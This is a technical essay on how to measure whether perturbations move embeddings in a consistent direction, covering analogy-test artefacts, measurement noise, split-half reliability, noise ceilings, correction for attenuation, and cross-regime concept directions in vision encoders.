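Results depend on which comparison a paper chooses. In *DiRGeo* (2026), a model learned to distinguish the actual movements of image embeddings from false ones. For CLIP embeddings and changes in global appearance, it succeeded 99.6% of the time against reversed movements and 99.5% against random directions, but 96.2% against other movements from the same family of changes. Distinguishing a movement from a random direction is easy and gives little evidence that the movement is specific to the example.

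Two differences can have a high cosine just because they share a word or reference point. Suppose a, b and c are the vectors of three unrelated words, and that they are perpendicular and equally long. The differences a − c and b − c have a dot product of |c|², and each has length √2 |c|, so their cosine is 0.5. It is above zero only because both differences contain −c. Pairs such as Chicago–Illinois and Springfield–Illinois have this problem.

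The same problem occurs on a larger scale in cell biology. Researchers usually subtract one average of untreated cells from every perturbed profile, as in Gao's screens, so any bias in that average enters every measured change. *Diversity by Design* (2025) varied this bias in simulations and in two real datasets. As the bias grew, the average response to all perturbations became a better prediction of each individual response, even though no model had learned anything.

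*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that perturbations entered a prediction model's decoder along one leading direction. That direction had a cosine of 0.98 to 1.00 with the mean response of all held-out perturbations, which is the shift that perturbed cells share relative to controls. This shift may reflect biology or a difference in how the control cells were handled, and the cosine alone cannot distinguish the two.

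The remedy is to build random pairs that share a word or a control in the same way and use their agreement as the baseline. With cells, one can also split the controls in half and use each half's average as the reference for a different group of responses.

Another option is to subtract what all perturbations have in common, as *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) does. It draws each word on 96 background images and subtracts the embeddings of the same images with the lettering scrambled. It then subtracts the average response over the whole vocabulary of 1,481 words and names plus 80 invented words, leaving what is specific to each word. Subtracting the average makes sense for comparing different perturbations, but with a single perturbation it would remove the direction being tested.

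### The word-analogy tests

Researchers first had to distinguish real from apparent agreement between examples when they studied word vectors. To answer "a is to a* as b is to what?", the offset method of Mikolov, Yih and Zweig computes b + a* − a and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", it should return "queen". The usual version excludes the three words in the question from the answers. High accuracy on these questions became the standard evidence that word vectors encode relations as consistent offsets.

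Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, compared the offset method with baselines that ignore or misuse the offset. On plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of b was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. Singular and plural forms are close together, so almost any small step from "banana" ends nearest to "bananas". Over all categories, in one set of vectors, the offset method scored 60% and returning the nearest neighbour of b scored 24%.

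When Linzen allowed the question words as answers, the method returned b 93% of the time. He also reversed the questions, so that "debug is to debugging" became "debugging is to debug". Reversal flips the sign of every offset but leaves the cosines between them unchanged, so a pure test of offset agreement should give the same score. Instead, accuracy fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals and from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states. The second drop is partly because a state has many cities, so the reversed question has more than one correct answer.

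Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the test on a harder collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Accuracy with GloVe vectors was 1.3% when the cosine between b and the correct answer was below 0.1, and 85.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. Overall accuracy fell from 26.1% to 6.0% when the question words were allowed as answers.

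Rogers and colleagues used ten pairs, each a verb with and without "re-", to look for the counterpart of "marry". Only apply–reapply led to "remarry". Acquire–reacquire led to "fiancée", and three other pairs led to "marries". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" is the same in all ten questions, so closeness cannot explain the different answers, and the offsets must differ.

Rogers and colleagues suggested that the method tends to return b because the offsets are small. Fournier and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors. The angle between the offsets explains the failure better. Suppose the word vectors have length 1 and the two offsets are equally long. Adding the offset from one pair to b lands closer to b* than to b only if the angle between the offsets is less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). Real offsets rarely agree that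 well, so the method fails even with moderate agreement when the question words are allowed as answers. Excluding those words lets it succeed even when the offsets don't agree at all.

Fournier and colleagues measured the agreement directly. Their offset concentration score is the mean pairwise cosine, C. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine between two true offsets exceeds a cosine between two offsets from shuffled pairs, so 0.5 means that correct pairing makes no difference. These are their results for word2vec vectors on the Bigger Analogy Test Set:

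| Type of relation | C, true pairs | C, shuffled pairs | C, mismatched categories | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student–students) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.175 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (bake–baker) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.173 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (Athens–Greece) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.223 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic (sofa–couch) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.134 | 0.539 |

The mismatched categories pair unrelated words, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. For three of the four types, these pairs agree better than the real ones. Pairs of random words have a C of zero, so this agreement comes from the positions of whole classes of words. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling lowers agreement only from 0.198 to 0.170.

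The direct measures also rank the sets of word vectors differently from the standard test. On inflections, word2vec scored 69% on the standard test and Numberbatch 36%, but Numberbatch had the higher pairing consistency, 0.924 against 0.851.

Pairing consistency measures how reliably true pairs can be told from shuffled ones, but it reveals little about how much of each offset lies along the shared direction. For inflections, where the evidence is best, C is 0.295, so a single direction captures roughly 30% of the squared length. Fournier and Dunbar (2021) note in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* that offsets tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but agree more than unmatched pairs do. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, still lists among the offset method's problems the dependence on closeness found by Linzen and by Rogers and colleagues.

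### Separate clusters without agreement

A plot can suggest agreement that nobody has measured. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how rewording a prompt affects the quality of a language model's answers in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They had another model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions twice in each of five ways: paraphrasing it, adding irrelevant background, changing its style, making it vaguer, and adding typos and other noise. To check that the five types differed, they subtracted the original's embedding from each rewrite's and plotted these response vectors on their principal components.

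The five perturbation types formed separate clusters. The average cosine was about 0.22 between types, and about 0.12 between typos and the other types. Xie and colleagues concluded that the five types move the embedding in highly independent directions.

The plot does not show that each type has its own direction that all its examples follow. This is clearest for the vaguer rewrites, whose cluster lies near the origin. The origin marks zero movement, so points scattered around it can represent responses in every direction.

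Responses in a cluster may point in very different directions even when the cluster is far from the origin. Suppose each type 1 response consists of 1 unit along axis 1 plus 5 units in a random direction spread over 500 other dimensions, and type 2 is the same with axis 2. The random part is spread so thinly that no single dimension contains much of it, so principal component analysis finds the consistent difference between the types along axes 1 and 2. The plot then shows two cleanly separated clusters. Yet the cosine between two responses of the same type is only about 1/26, or 0.04, and the best fixed shift for a type captures about 4% of the responses' squared length.

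The cosine of 0.22 between types is also hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues describe the encoder only as "the embedding function used in our experiments", so its dimension and the chance level are unknown. In 768 dimensions, 0.22 would be about six times 1/√D, which is high for directions that are supposed to be independent. Some of this similarity may arise because the response vectors of all ten rewrites of an instruction start from the same original embedding.

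Xie and colleagues report how similar the types are to one another, but not how well the responses within a type agree. Checking this would require the mean pairwise cosine between rewrites of different instructions, both within each type and between types. If the cosine within a type were also about 0.22, the types would have no directions of their own, even if the plot separated them well.

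## Noise and small effects

Response vectors can point in different directions even when a perturbation moves every example the same way, because measurement noise has a different direction each time. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, noise that is small in each coordinate can add up to a vector longer than the effect.

### A fixed shift plus noise

Suppose the true response of every example is the same vector, with length s and the direction of a unit vector v, and that measuring it adds noise:

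d_i = s v + e_i

Each of the D coordinates of e_i is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is independent of the other coordinates and of the other examples. Since v has length 1, the cosine between d_i and v is d_i · v divided by |d_i|. We can work out the two parts separately:

- d_i · v = s + e_i · v. The second term is the noise along a single direction, so it averages zero and is usually about σ in size.
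- |d_i|² = s² + 2s(e_i · v) + |e_i|². The middle term averages zero. The last term adds up D squared noise values that average σ² each, so it is close to Dσ².

The expected cosine with the true direction is therefore approximately

s / √(s² + Dσ²)

With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and D = 768, this is 1/√8.68, or about 0.34. The noise in any one coordinate is only a tenth of the length of the effect, but over 768 coordinates it adds up to a vector of length about 2.8, nearly all of it perpendicular to v.

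Averaging the responses of n examples leaves s v unchanged and divides the noise variance by n, so the cosine between the mean response and v is about s / √(s² + Dσ²/n). For 100 examples, the cosine is 1/√1.0768, or about 0.96.

The same shift is exactly right for every example here, but the global direction scores poorly on the measures used so far. Two different examples have an expected cosine of s² / (s² + Dσ²), which is 0.12. The best fixed shift captures about 12% of the squared length, and the other 88% is noise that no model could predict. Low agreement between examples can therefore coexist with a real global direction, which 100 examples are enough to estimate well.

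The length of the effect has a large influence on all these numbers. The table keeps σ = 0.1 and D = 768 and varies only s:

| True effect s | Cosine of one example with v | Mean pairwise cosine | Cosine of the mean of 100 with v | Examples needed for the mean to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 364 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 4 |

The perturbation is perfectly consistent in all three rows, so a difference in agreement between two perturbations may mean only that one has a larger effect.

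Noise also makes small effects look bigger than they are. The squared length of the mean response averages s² + Dσ²/n, so with 100 examples and no effect, the measured effect size would be about 0.28. A true effect of 0.3 would measure about 0.41. Averaging the dot products d_i · d_j over all pairs of different examples estimates s² without the extra term, because independent noise vectors have an expected dot product of zero.

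When the noise variance differs across coordinates, as it usually does in practice, the total noise variance over all coordinates replaces Dσ², and the cosines of individual examples vary more around their expected value. Noise that examples share is a more serious problem, because averaging more examples does not remove it. For example, if all the perturbed examples went through the encoder in one batch and all the originals in another, a difference between the batches enters every response.

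### What can be noisy about a frozen encoder

A frozen encoder, whose weights no longer change, in principle returns the same vector whenever it gets the same input. A measured response vector can still change between measurements for several reasons.

The processing may be random by design. Some image pipelines cut a random crop from each photograph before encoding it. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's activations to zero during training. Users normally switch it off afterwards, but they sometimes leave it on by accident or to get a spread of outputs.

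Outputs also vary numerically because computers round the result of each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that graphics processors may add in a different order depending on the program and on how many requests they handle together, so fixing the random seed does not guarantee identical outputs. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) focuses on the batch, meaning the other requests handled at the same time. The same input on the same machine can produce slightly different numbers when those other requests change.

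These differences are usually tiny, and should be negligible compared with the effect of inserting "not" into a sentence. *Valori* (2025) ran one sentence encoder, with the same code and the same sentences, on a Windows PC and on a MacBook with a different type of processor. It compared the raw bits of the embeddings because the differences would not show up in ordinary printed output.

But rounding can change a ranking when the values are close together. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* ran identical data three times through scGPT, an encoder for the gene activity of single cells. Each time, the paper ranked 24 genetic perturbations by agreement, and the rank correlations with a reference were 0.575, 0.633 and 0.630. Ranking by effect size gave the same correlation in every run, and with 1,832 perturbations the runs differed only in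 the fifth decimal place.

The input may be noisy before it reaches the encoder. Sequencing a single cell captures only a sample of its RNA molecules, so measuring the same cell twice, if that were possible, would give different results. Adding random noise to audio also changes the input differently each time.

Imperfect pairs are often the largest source of noise. If the "after" photograph shows a similar kitchen rather than the same one, the response vector includes the difference between the kitchens. Satellite images from before and after a flood may also differ in season and sun angle.

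Whether these mismatches count as noise depends on what counts as measuring the same example again. Encoding the same two photographs of different kitchens twice gives the same response vector. The mismatch changes only if measuring again means pairing the first photograph with one of a new kitchen. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) make this choice explicit for recordings of brain activity. They define the reproducible part of a recording as its expected value given everything that stays fixed within a trial, and the noise as the remainder.

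*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measured how much a language model's accuracy on each of many problems improved over a training run, estimating each accuracy from 64 sampled answers. Sampling error accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variance in a single run's gains, and another 28% to 36% was common to independent runs. By subtraction, more than half the variance was specific to the particular run. A researcher would count that part as signal if they repeated only the sampling, but as noise if they repeated the training.

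Movement that is specific to one example but repeats every time is not noise. If blur always moves the kitchen by (4, 3) and the street by (0, −3), the responses differ because the encoder treats the two photographs differently. With a frozen encoder, true pairs and a fixed edit, the response vectors repeat almost to the last digit, so encoder noise cannot explain why they differ between examples. Noise is a much more plausible explanation for differences in data from cells, matched photographs or random perturbations.

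We cannot use the model at the start of this section to determine whether each e_i is noise, because it would give the same cosines if e_i were a repeatable movement specific to example i.

### Agreement and effect size in single cells

A single-cell CRISPR screen can measure how thousands of cells respond to thousands of perturbations in one experiment. Each cell receives a guide, a short piece of RNA that leads a protein to a chosen gene, and the protein switches that gene off, turns it down or turns it up. Sequencing measures the activity of each cell's genes. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* covers six datasets from such screens, with 2,285 perturbations.

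It reduces each cell's profile to 50 numbers with a linear method similar to principal component analysis. A perturbed cell's response vector is its position minus the average position of the control cells, in which no gene was targeted. The study calls A, the mean cosine to the mean direction, "coherence", and effect size is again the length of the mean response.

Across perturbations, the rank correlation between coherence and effect size ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset. Energy distance, a different measure of effect size, explained 89% to 96% of the variance in the coherence ranks. It compares the distances between perturbed and control cells with the distances within each group, so it also reflects how widely the cells scatter. The length of the mean response explained 71% to 95%. The noise formula predicts roughly this pattern, since the expected cosine depends on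 both the effect and the scatter.

The study checked whether the relationship was an artefact of its method:

- It recomputed both quantities from scGPT embeddings. The correlations were 0.85 to 0.94 on the four datasets with enough perturbations for a stable ranking.
- Guides sometimes fail, and cells that did not respond would make a perturbation look both weak and incoherent. Keeping only the cells that had apparently responded changed the correlation by between −0.05 and +0.03. The check is a rough one, because two standard methods for identifying responding cells agreed on only 68% of cells in the dataset where the study compared them.
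- It also used a measure of size that it estimated gene by gene, without response vectors. This measure tracked coherence nearly as closely as it tracked the length of the mean response in most datasets.

Most of the apparent findings about coherence turned out to reflect effect size. In one dataset, perturbing two genes at once seemed to produce more coherent responses than perturbing one (the rank correlation between coherence and the number of genes perturbed was 0.42). After controlling for effect size, the correlation was −0.05.

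The most informative test compared different guides for the same gene. These are separate reagents in separate cells, so if two guides produce the same mean response, that is good evidence that the response is reproducible. If coherence measured reproducibility, guides for high-coherence genes should agree better. Over 104 genes, the correlation between coherence and guide agreement was 0.33 before controlling for effect size and 0.006 after, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.23. A smaller dataset of 23 genes gave 0.18, with an interval that also included zero. These tests provide no good evidence that coherence measures reproducibility, though they cannot rule out a modest relationship.

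*Directional coherence and effect magnitude* argues that the coupling is an empirical finding, because a small uniform response and a large scattered one are both geometrically possible. That is true, but if individual cells scatter about equally under every perturbation, coherence depends only on effect size and increases with it, as in the table above. The formula levels off as the cosine approaches 1, and the measured curves also flatten at large effect sizes.

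The design makes equal scatter likely. Since nobody can measure a cell both before and after the perturbation, the study subtracts the control centroid μ, which changes what the response vector contains:

x_i − μ = (x_i − start_i) + (start_i − μ)

Here x_i is the cell's measured position and start_i is the position it would have had without the perturbation. The first bracket is the cell's response to the perturbation. The second is the difference between the cell's starting state and the average control cell, which has nothing to do with the perturbation. Because of this second term, coherence would still be well below 1 if a gene knockdown moved every cell by the same vector and there were no measurement error. Each dataset has one control population, so this extra scatter should be similar for all perturbations in the dataset.

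In one check, the study replaced the control centroid with each cell's 50 nearest control cells, and the correlations stayed between 0.93 and 0.99. This does not remove the problem, because the control cells nearest to a perturbed cell may not resemble that cell as it was before the perturbation.

The mean also includes the cell being scored, so pure noise would score between 0.10 and 0.14 with the study's 50 to 100 cells for each perturbation. One group of perturbations had a median coherence of only 0.16.

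The study is good evidence that coherence adds little beyond effect size in this kind of data. It is much weaker evidence about whether cells that start in different states respond in different directions, because every vector mixes starting states with responses.

### Split-half reliability

Split-half reliability is the usual way to summarise how much of a measurement is repeatable. The experimenter divides repeated measurements into two random halves, averages each half, and computes the correlation or cosine between the two averages, usually over many random divisions.

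Take 100 repeated measurements of the same response in the worked example, with s = 1, σ = 0.1 and D = 768. Each half-average has a squared noise length of 7.68/50 = 0.154, so the expected cosine between the two is 1/1.154 = 0.87. This is too low as a description of the full average, which has twice as much data. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for the difference. If r is the split-half value, the reliability of the full average is

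R = 2r / (1 + r)

Here R = 1.73/1.87 = 0.93. Two independent averages of 100 measurements would have the same expected cosine, 1/1.0768.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this method to study how irrelevant context changes a language model's answers. It asked each question 20 times with the extra context and 20 times without, and took the difference as that question's response, a single number. The split-half correlation averaged 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.50 on the hardest-to-measure one. After the Spearman–Brown correction, reliability on the first benchmark was at least 0.75 for all eight models.

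A split-half comparison tests reproducibility only if the two halves differ in everything that counts as noise. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude* split the cells of each perturbation in half and compared the two mean responses, but warned against treating their agreement as evidence of reproducibility. Both halves come from the same experiment and use the same control centroid, so an error in the centroid shifts both mean responses the same way and makes them agree.

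*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) randomly divides an embedding's coordinates into two sets and checks whether the distances between examples have the same ranking in both. The score depends on the choice of axes. Rotating one representation, which leaves all its distances and angles unchanged, reduced its score from 0.903 to nearly zero. A frozen encoder with no noise could therefore score high or low, so the score doesn't measure noise.

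### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach, given how repeatable the measurements are. Maier and colleagues define it as the correlation between the noise-free signal and the measured one. If the signal has variance σ_s², one measurement has noise variance σ_e², and n repeats go into the average, the ceiling is

√(σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_e²/n))

The cosine between the mean of the measurements and the true direction is the square root of the mean's reliability. In the worked example, with 100 measurements, it is √0.93 = 0.96. You can recover this cosine from split halves without knowing the true direction.

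Even a perfect prediction of the true shift would have an average cosine of only 0.34 with individual measured responses. A model that scores 0.30 is therefore close to this ceiling, though far from 1.

The highest correlation a model's predictions can reach with the data is the square root of the data's reliability. People often use the reliability itself, and Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by van Bree and colleagues that pointed out this mistake. If the reliability is 0.64 and the predictions correlate 0.60 with the data, the maximum is √0.64 = 0.80, and the model has reached 75% of it. Dividing by the reliability would give 94%. In terms of variance, the formula in *What Will Post-Training Fix?* gives 0.60²/0.64, or 56% of what a model could explain.

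If the model's predictions vary between training runs, that variation also lowers the achievable score. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which predicts people's judgements of whether images look authentic, calculates the achievable score by multiplying the reliability of the human ratings by the reliability of the predictions and taking the square root.

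Maier and colleagues derived formulas for several common estimators of the ceiling and tested them on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known. They also compared them on real ones, including brain scans of 16 people watching an episode of the television series *Sherlock*. The estimators go wrong in different ways:

- **Repeats that are not identical.** Different people, or one person on different days, may respond to the same film in repeatable but different ways. The split-half method treats these differences as noise, so its estimate is too low. For averaged responses the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
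- **Noise that repeats share.** If a slow drift in the scanner affects two repeats in the same way, the estimators treat it as signal and the ceiling comes out too high.
- **Weak signals.** An estimate of the signal's variance can be negative by chance. The usual practice is to replace negative values with zero and keep the values that are too high by chance, which biases the ceiling upwards when the signal is weak and the recording is short.
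- **Scoring a single repeat against an average.** When the repeats are identical apart from noise, leaving the scored repeat out of the average gives an estimate below the true ceiling, and including it normally gives one above. When the repeats differ, both can settle below the true ceiling. In the simulations, the version that includes the scored repeat fell below it from about eight repeats onwards.

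If only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by that bound, capped at 1.

The ceiling describes only the measurements. A prediction model may have a lower ceiling of its own, for example if its decoder can produce only a few directions of cell response.

### Correcting agreement for noise

Independent noise makes two measured quantities look less related than they are. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of gene activity in yeast, explains why. Errors in the two quantities cancel on average in the covariance, which is the top of the correlation formula. They don't cancel in the variances at the bottom, so the correlation shrinks. Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses the shrinkage:

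true correlation = observed correlation / √(R_x R_y)

R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of the two measurements. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.72, the corrected value is 0.30/√(0.50 × 0.72) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50.

The same argument works for cosines between response vectors, with the cosine between two measurements of the same example as the reliability. Keep s = 1 and a total squared scatter of 7.68, and vary how much of the scatter repeats:

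| What the scatter consists of | Same example, measured twice | Two different examples | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All noise | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Half noise, half repeatable movement | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| All repeatable movement | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The observed agreement between examples is the same in all three rows. Measuring each example twice shows whether noise explains all, some or none of the disagreement.

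*The Illusion of Robustness* used the same reasoning to rule out noise. It found that the effects of irrelevant context on individual questions had correlations near zero between language models. Because the measurements had reliabilities of at least 0.75, a true correlation of 0.5 would still appear as 0.375 or more on average. Measurement noise therefore could not have hidden a strong relationship, and the models really were vulnerable on different questions.

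Spearman's formula assumes that errors are independent of the true values and of each other. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) lists these conditions as covariances that must all be zero. Correlated errors can also increase the observed correlation, as *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows, and dividing by the reliabilities then makes the result worse.

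Response vectors easily break these conditions, because each is a difference between two embeddings. Suppose all the scatter is noise, half from the original embedding and half from the perturbed one. If the experimenter measures only the perturbed embedding again and subtracts the same original from both, the two responses share the original's noise. Their cosine is then 0.56 instead of 0.12, and the corrected agreement is 0.21 when it should be 1. The result would look like the middle row of the table, so both embeddings need to be measured again.

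The correction also becomes unstable when reliability is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* simulated psychological tests of how well people suppress automatic responses. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. For response vectors, averaging the reliabilities over many examples before dividing is safer than correcting each pair separately.

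The reliabilities and the correlation must also be based on the same amount of data. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which studies the effects of changing individual components of a language model, divides a correlation computed from all the data by reliabilities computed from halves. Estimates from half the data are less reliable, so this tends to overcorrect, and the paper treats the result as a diagnostic, not as an estimate of the true correlation. When the split-half reliability of an effect is below 0.3, the paper calls the effect unresolvable and does not take a small correlation as evidence that no relationship exists.

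## Responses that depend on the starting point

Measuring every example twice separates the part of each response vector that repeats from the part that does not. The repeatable parts may still differ between examples, and one reason is state dependence, meaning that the response can depend on the starting point.

Write z_i for the unperturbed embedding of example i, and m(z) for the average response of examples that start at z. Then

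d_i = m(z_i) + e_i

If m(z) is the same vector everywhere, this is the fixed shift plus noise. If it changes with z, the response is state-dependent. The remainder e_i contains the encoder noise, but also any repeatable movement that the starting embedding does not predict, perhaps because it depends on details of the photograph that the encoder discarded. With many examples, the average squared length of the responses splits into three parts:

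mean |d_i|² = |d̄|² + mean |m(z_i) − d̄|² + mean |e_i|²

A fixed shift can capture only the first part. A rule that knows where each example started can also capture the second.

### Four forms of state dependence

The expected response can vary with the starting point in several ways. In every row below except the last, half of the starting points respond with one of the two vectors shown and half with the other. In the last row, the response directions are spread evenly over a half-circle.

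| Form | Responses | Mean pairwise cosine | Share captured by a fixed shift | Share captured by the best line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different lengths along one line | (1, 0) and (3, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Different signs | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A separate direction for each group | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A direction that turns gradually | length 1, turning through 180° | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

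Differences in length matter little because one direction still describes every example. The last two rows have similar scores, so the scores don't show whether the direction differs between separate groups or turns gradually. The difference appears between the extremes. When the direction turns gradually, examples that start close together always respond in nearly the same direction, and there is no natural boundary between groups.

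If half of the examples respond with (1, 0) and the other half with (0, 1), the mean response is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and a cosine of 0.71 with every response. The mean direction captures only half of the squared length, and no example moves along it, though a cosine of 0.71 would look like strong agreement in most papers. Every other line through the origin in this plane also captures half, so the top uncentred singular vector is arbitrary. With k equally large groups of unit responses in mutually perpendicular directions, the cosine with the mean falls to 1/√k and the share of the squared length it captures falls to 1/k.

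Groups that respond differently are harder to notice when their sizes are unequal. If 90% of examples respond with (1, 0) and 10% with (0, 1), the average cosine with the mean response is 0.91 and a fixed shift captures 82% of the responses' squared length, but the minority's cosine with the mean is only 0.11.

Now suppose that the two groups are equally large and move in opposite directions, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The mean response is zero, and so is the effect size, although every embedding moved by 1 unit and each group agrees perfectly. The cosine with the mean is undefined. In real data the groups never balance exactly, so the mean would be a short vector whose direction depends on which group happened to be slightly larger. An experimenter who looked only at the mean would conclude that the perturbation does nothing. This could easily happen with a perturbation that erases content and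 so pulls all embeddings towards a common point, because examples on opposite sides of that point would move in opposite directions. (A rule of that type is an affine map, a linear map plus a constant shift.)

### Ten concepts in 46 vision encoders

Sonthalia and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence that directions differ between groups. They tested 46 vision encoders on ten concepts, such as the changes from two to three and from clean to dirty, each in several regimes. The change from two to three appears in handwritten digits, hands with raised fingers, rendered spheres and synthetic dots, while age appears in faces and hands. Seven concepts come from MIT-States, a collection of photographs of things in different states, and have 4 to 10 regimes each.

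Some of the encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, learned to match images with captions. Others learned from images alone, for instance by filling in hidden patches, and still others learned to predict human labels.

Within a regime, the study matched images by distance and computed the leave-one-out score. Across regimes, it averaged the cosine between each response in one regime and the mean response in another. For example, it compared the change from two raised fingers to three with the mean change from a handwritten 2 to a handwritten 3.

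The baseline used pairs of images drawn at random from all regimes of the concept in place of the pairs under evaluation. A score counted as above the baseline if it passed a one-sided t-test with a threshold of 0.05/m², where m is the number of regimes. The division by m² compensates for running m² tests at once.

Within regimes, 99.1% of 2,530 tests beat the baseline, compared with 52.2% of 13,984 tests across regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern "fragmented linearity", meaning that an encoder has a consistent direction for a concept inside each regime (local linearity) but no direction that holds across regimes (global linearity).

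The results vary widely by concept:

| Concept | Cross-regime tests above baseline | Correlation of local and global linearity (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young → old | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Foggy → sunny | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Ancient → modern | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Bright → dark | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Ripe → unripe | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| Clean → dirty | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| Two → three | 46.9% | 0.68 |
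| Cooked → raw | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| Dry → wet | 18.3% | 0.52 |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that objects and ages transfer well because the visual cue stays the same. Wrinkles show age on hands as well as faces, and a sketched horse has the shape of a photographed one. A handwritten 3 and three raised fingers share no such cue.

I would not put much weight on the overall figure of 52.2%, because 278 of each encoder's 304 cross-regime tests come from the seven MIT-States concepts, which have only 30 images per class in each regime. A simple average over the ten concepts is 67%. The percentages are also hard to compare between concepts, since a concept with ten regimes has a stricter threshold (0.0005) than one with four (0.003).

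### Two to three in a supervised encoder and in CLIP

The contrast is clearest for numbers. In a vision transformer (a common type of image network) trained on labelled images, scores within the four regimes ranged from 0.45 to 0.59. Only 4 of the 12 cross-regime scores beat the baseline, with values of 0.03 to 0.05. In CLIP, scores within regimes ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, and all 12 cross-regime scores beat the baseline, with values of 0.08 to 0.29.

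Two encoders that learned from images alone fall in between. In DINOv3, the directions for dots, fingers and spheres were weakly related to each other, with scores of 0.08 to 0.12, but none was related to the direction for handwritten digits. This makes sense because three dots, three fingers and three spheres are all groups of three things, while a digit is a symbol. In a masked autoencoder, only dots and spheres were related. Of the five encoders whose scores the study shows in full, CLIP and SigLIP are the only ones in which the digits share a direction with all the other regimes, and both learned from captions. A plausible explanation is that captions use the same word for a number in all four regimes, but the encoders also differ in their training data.

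A cross-regime score is low partly because individual responses scatter around their own regime's direction. If this scatter has no tendency to point towards the other regime's direction, then

cross-regime score ≈ (score within the evaluated regime) × (cosine between the two regimes' directions)

Dividing the cross-regime score by the score within the evaluated regime therefore estimates how similar the two directions are. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so the two estimates for each pair of regimes should agree. For CLIP they do:

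| Regimes | Direction from the first, responses from the second | Direction from the second, responses from the first | Estimated cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and spheres | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.40 and 0.41 |
| Fingers and digits | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| Fingers and spheres | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| Dots and digits | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 and 0.25 |
| Digits and spheres | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 and 0.24 |
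| Dots and fingers | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 and 0.16 |

Even in CLIP, which has a fragmentation score of zero, the directions for "two to three" are 66 to 81 degrees apart. They are partly similar, but a single direction would describe the four regimes poorly. In SigLIP, the estimate for dots and spheres reaches about 0.7. In the supervised transformer, it is about 0.1 or less for every pair that beat the baseline.

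### Does more local agreement bring more global agreement?

For every concept, encoders with stronger local linearity also tended to have stronger global linearity. Kendall's τ, the share of encoder pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, ranged from 0.38 to 0.89. For the concept "two to three", τ was 0.68, so the two scores gave the same order for about 84% of pairs. Sonthalia and colleagues read this as a trend towards representations that do not depend on the regime, and they do not claim that either kind of linearity causes the other.

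Part of the correlation is automatic because, by the formula above, an encoder with less scatter scores higher both within and across regimes, even if the angles between its regimes' directions are the same as in other encoders. For numbers, scatter doesn't seem to explain the whole correlation. The average estimated cosine between regimes is about 0.29 in CLIP and 0.42 in SigLIP, so the directions themselves are closer together in these encoders than in the supervised transformer. Repeating the correlation with the estimated cosines would be a better test. The 46 encoders are also not independent, since many are different sizes of the same model.

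Sonthalia and colleagues also used the mean response from one regime to classify images from another. They subtracted the new regime's average embedding, estimated from five random images per class, and classified each image by the sign of its projection onto the mean response. Encoders with higher global linearity were more accurate, with a τ of 0.77 for two to three, 0.66 for clean to dirty and 0.53 for foggy to sunny. Only the direction transfers between regimes, because the threshold depends on the new regime's average.

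### Approximate pairs and small cosines

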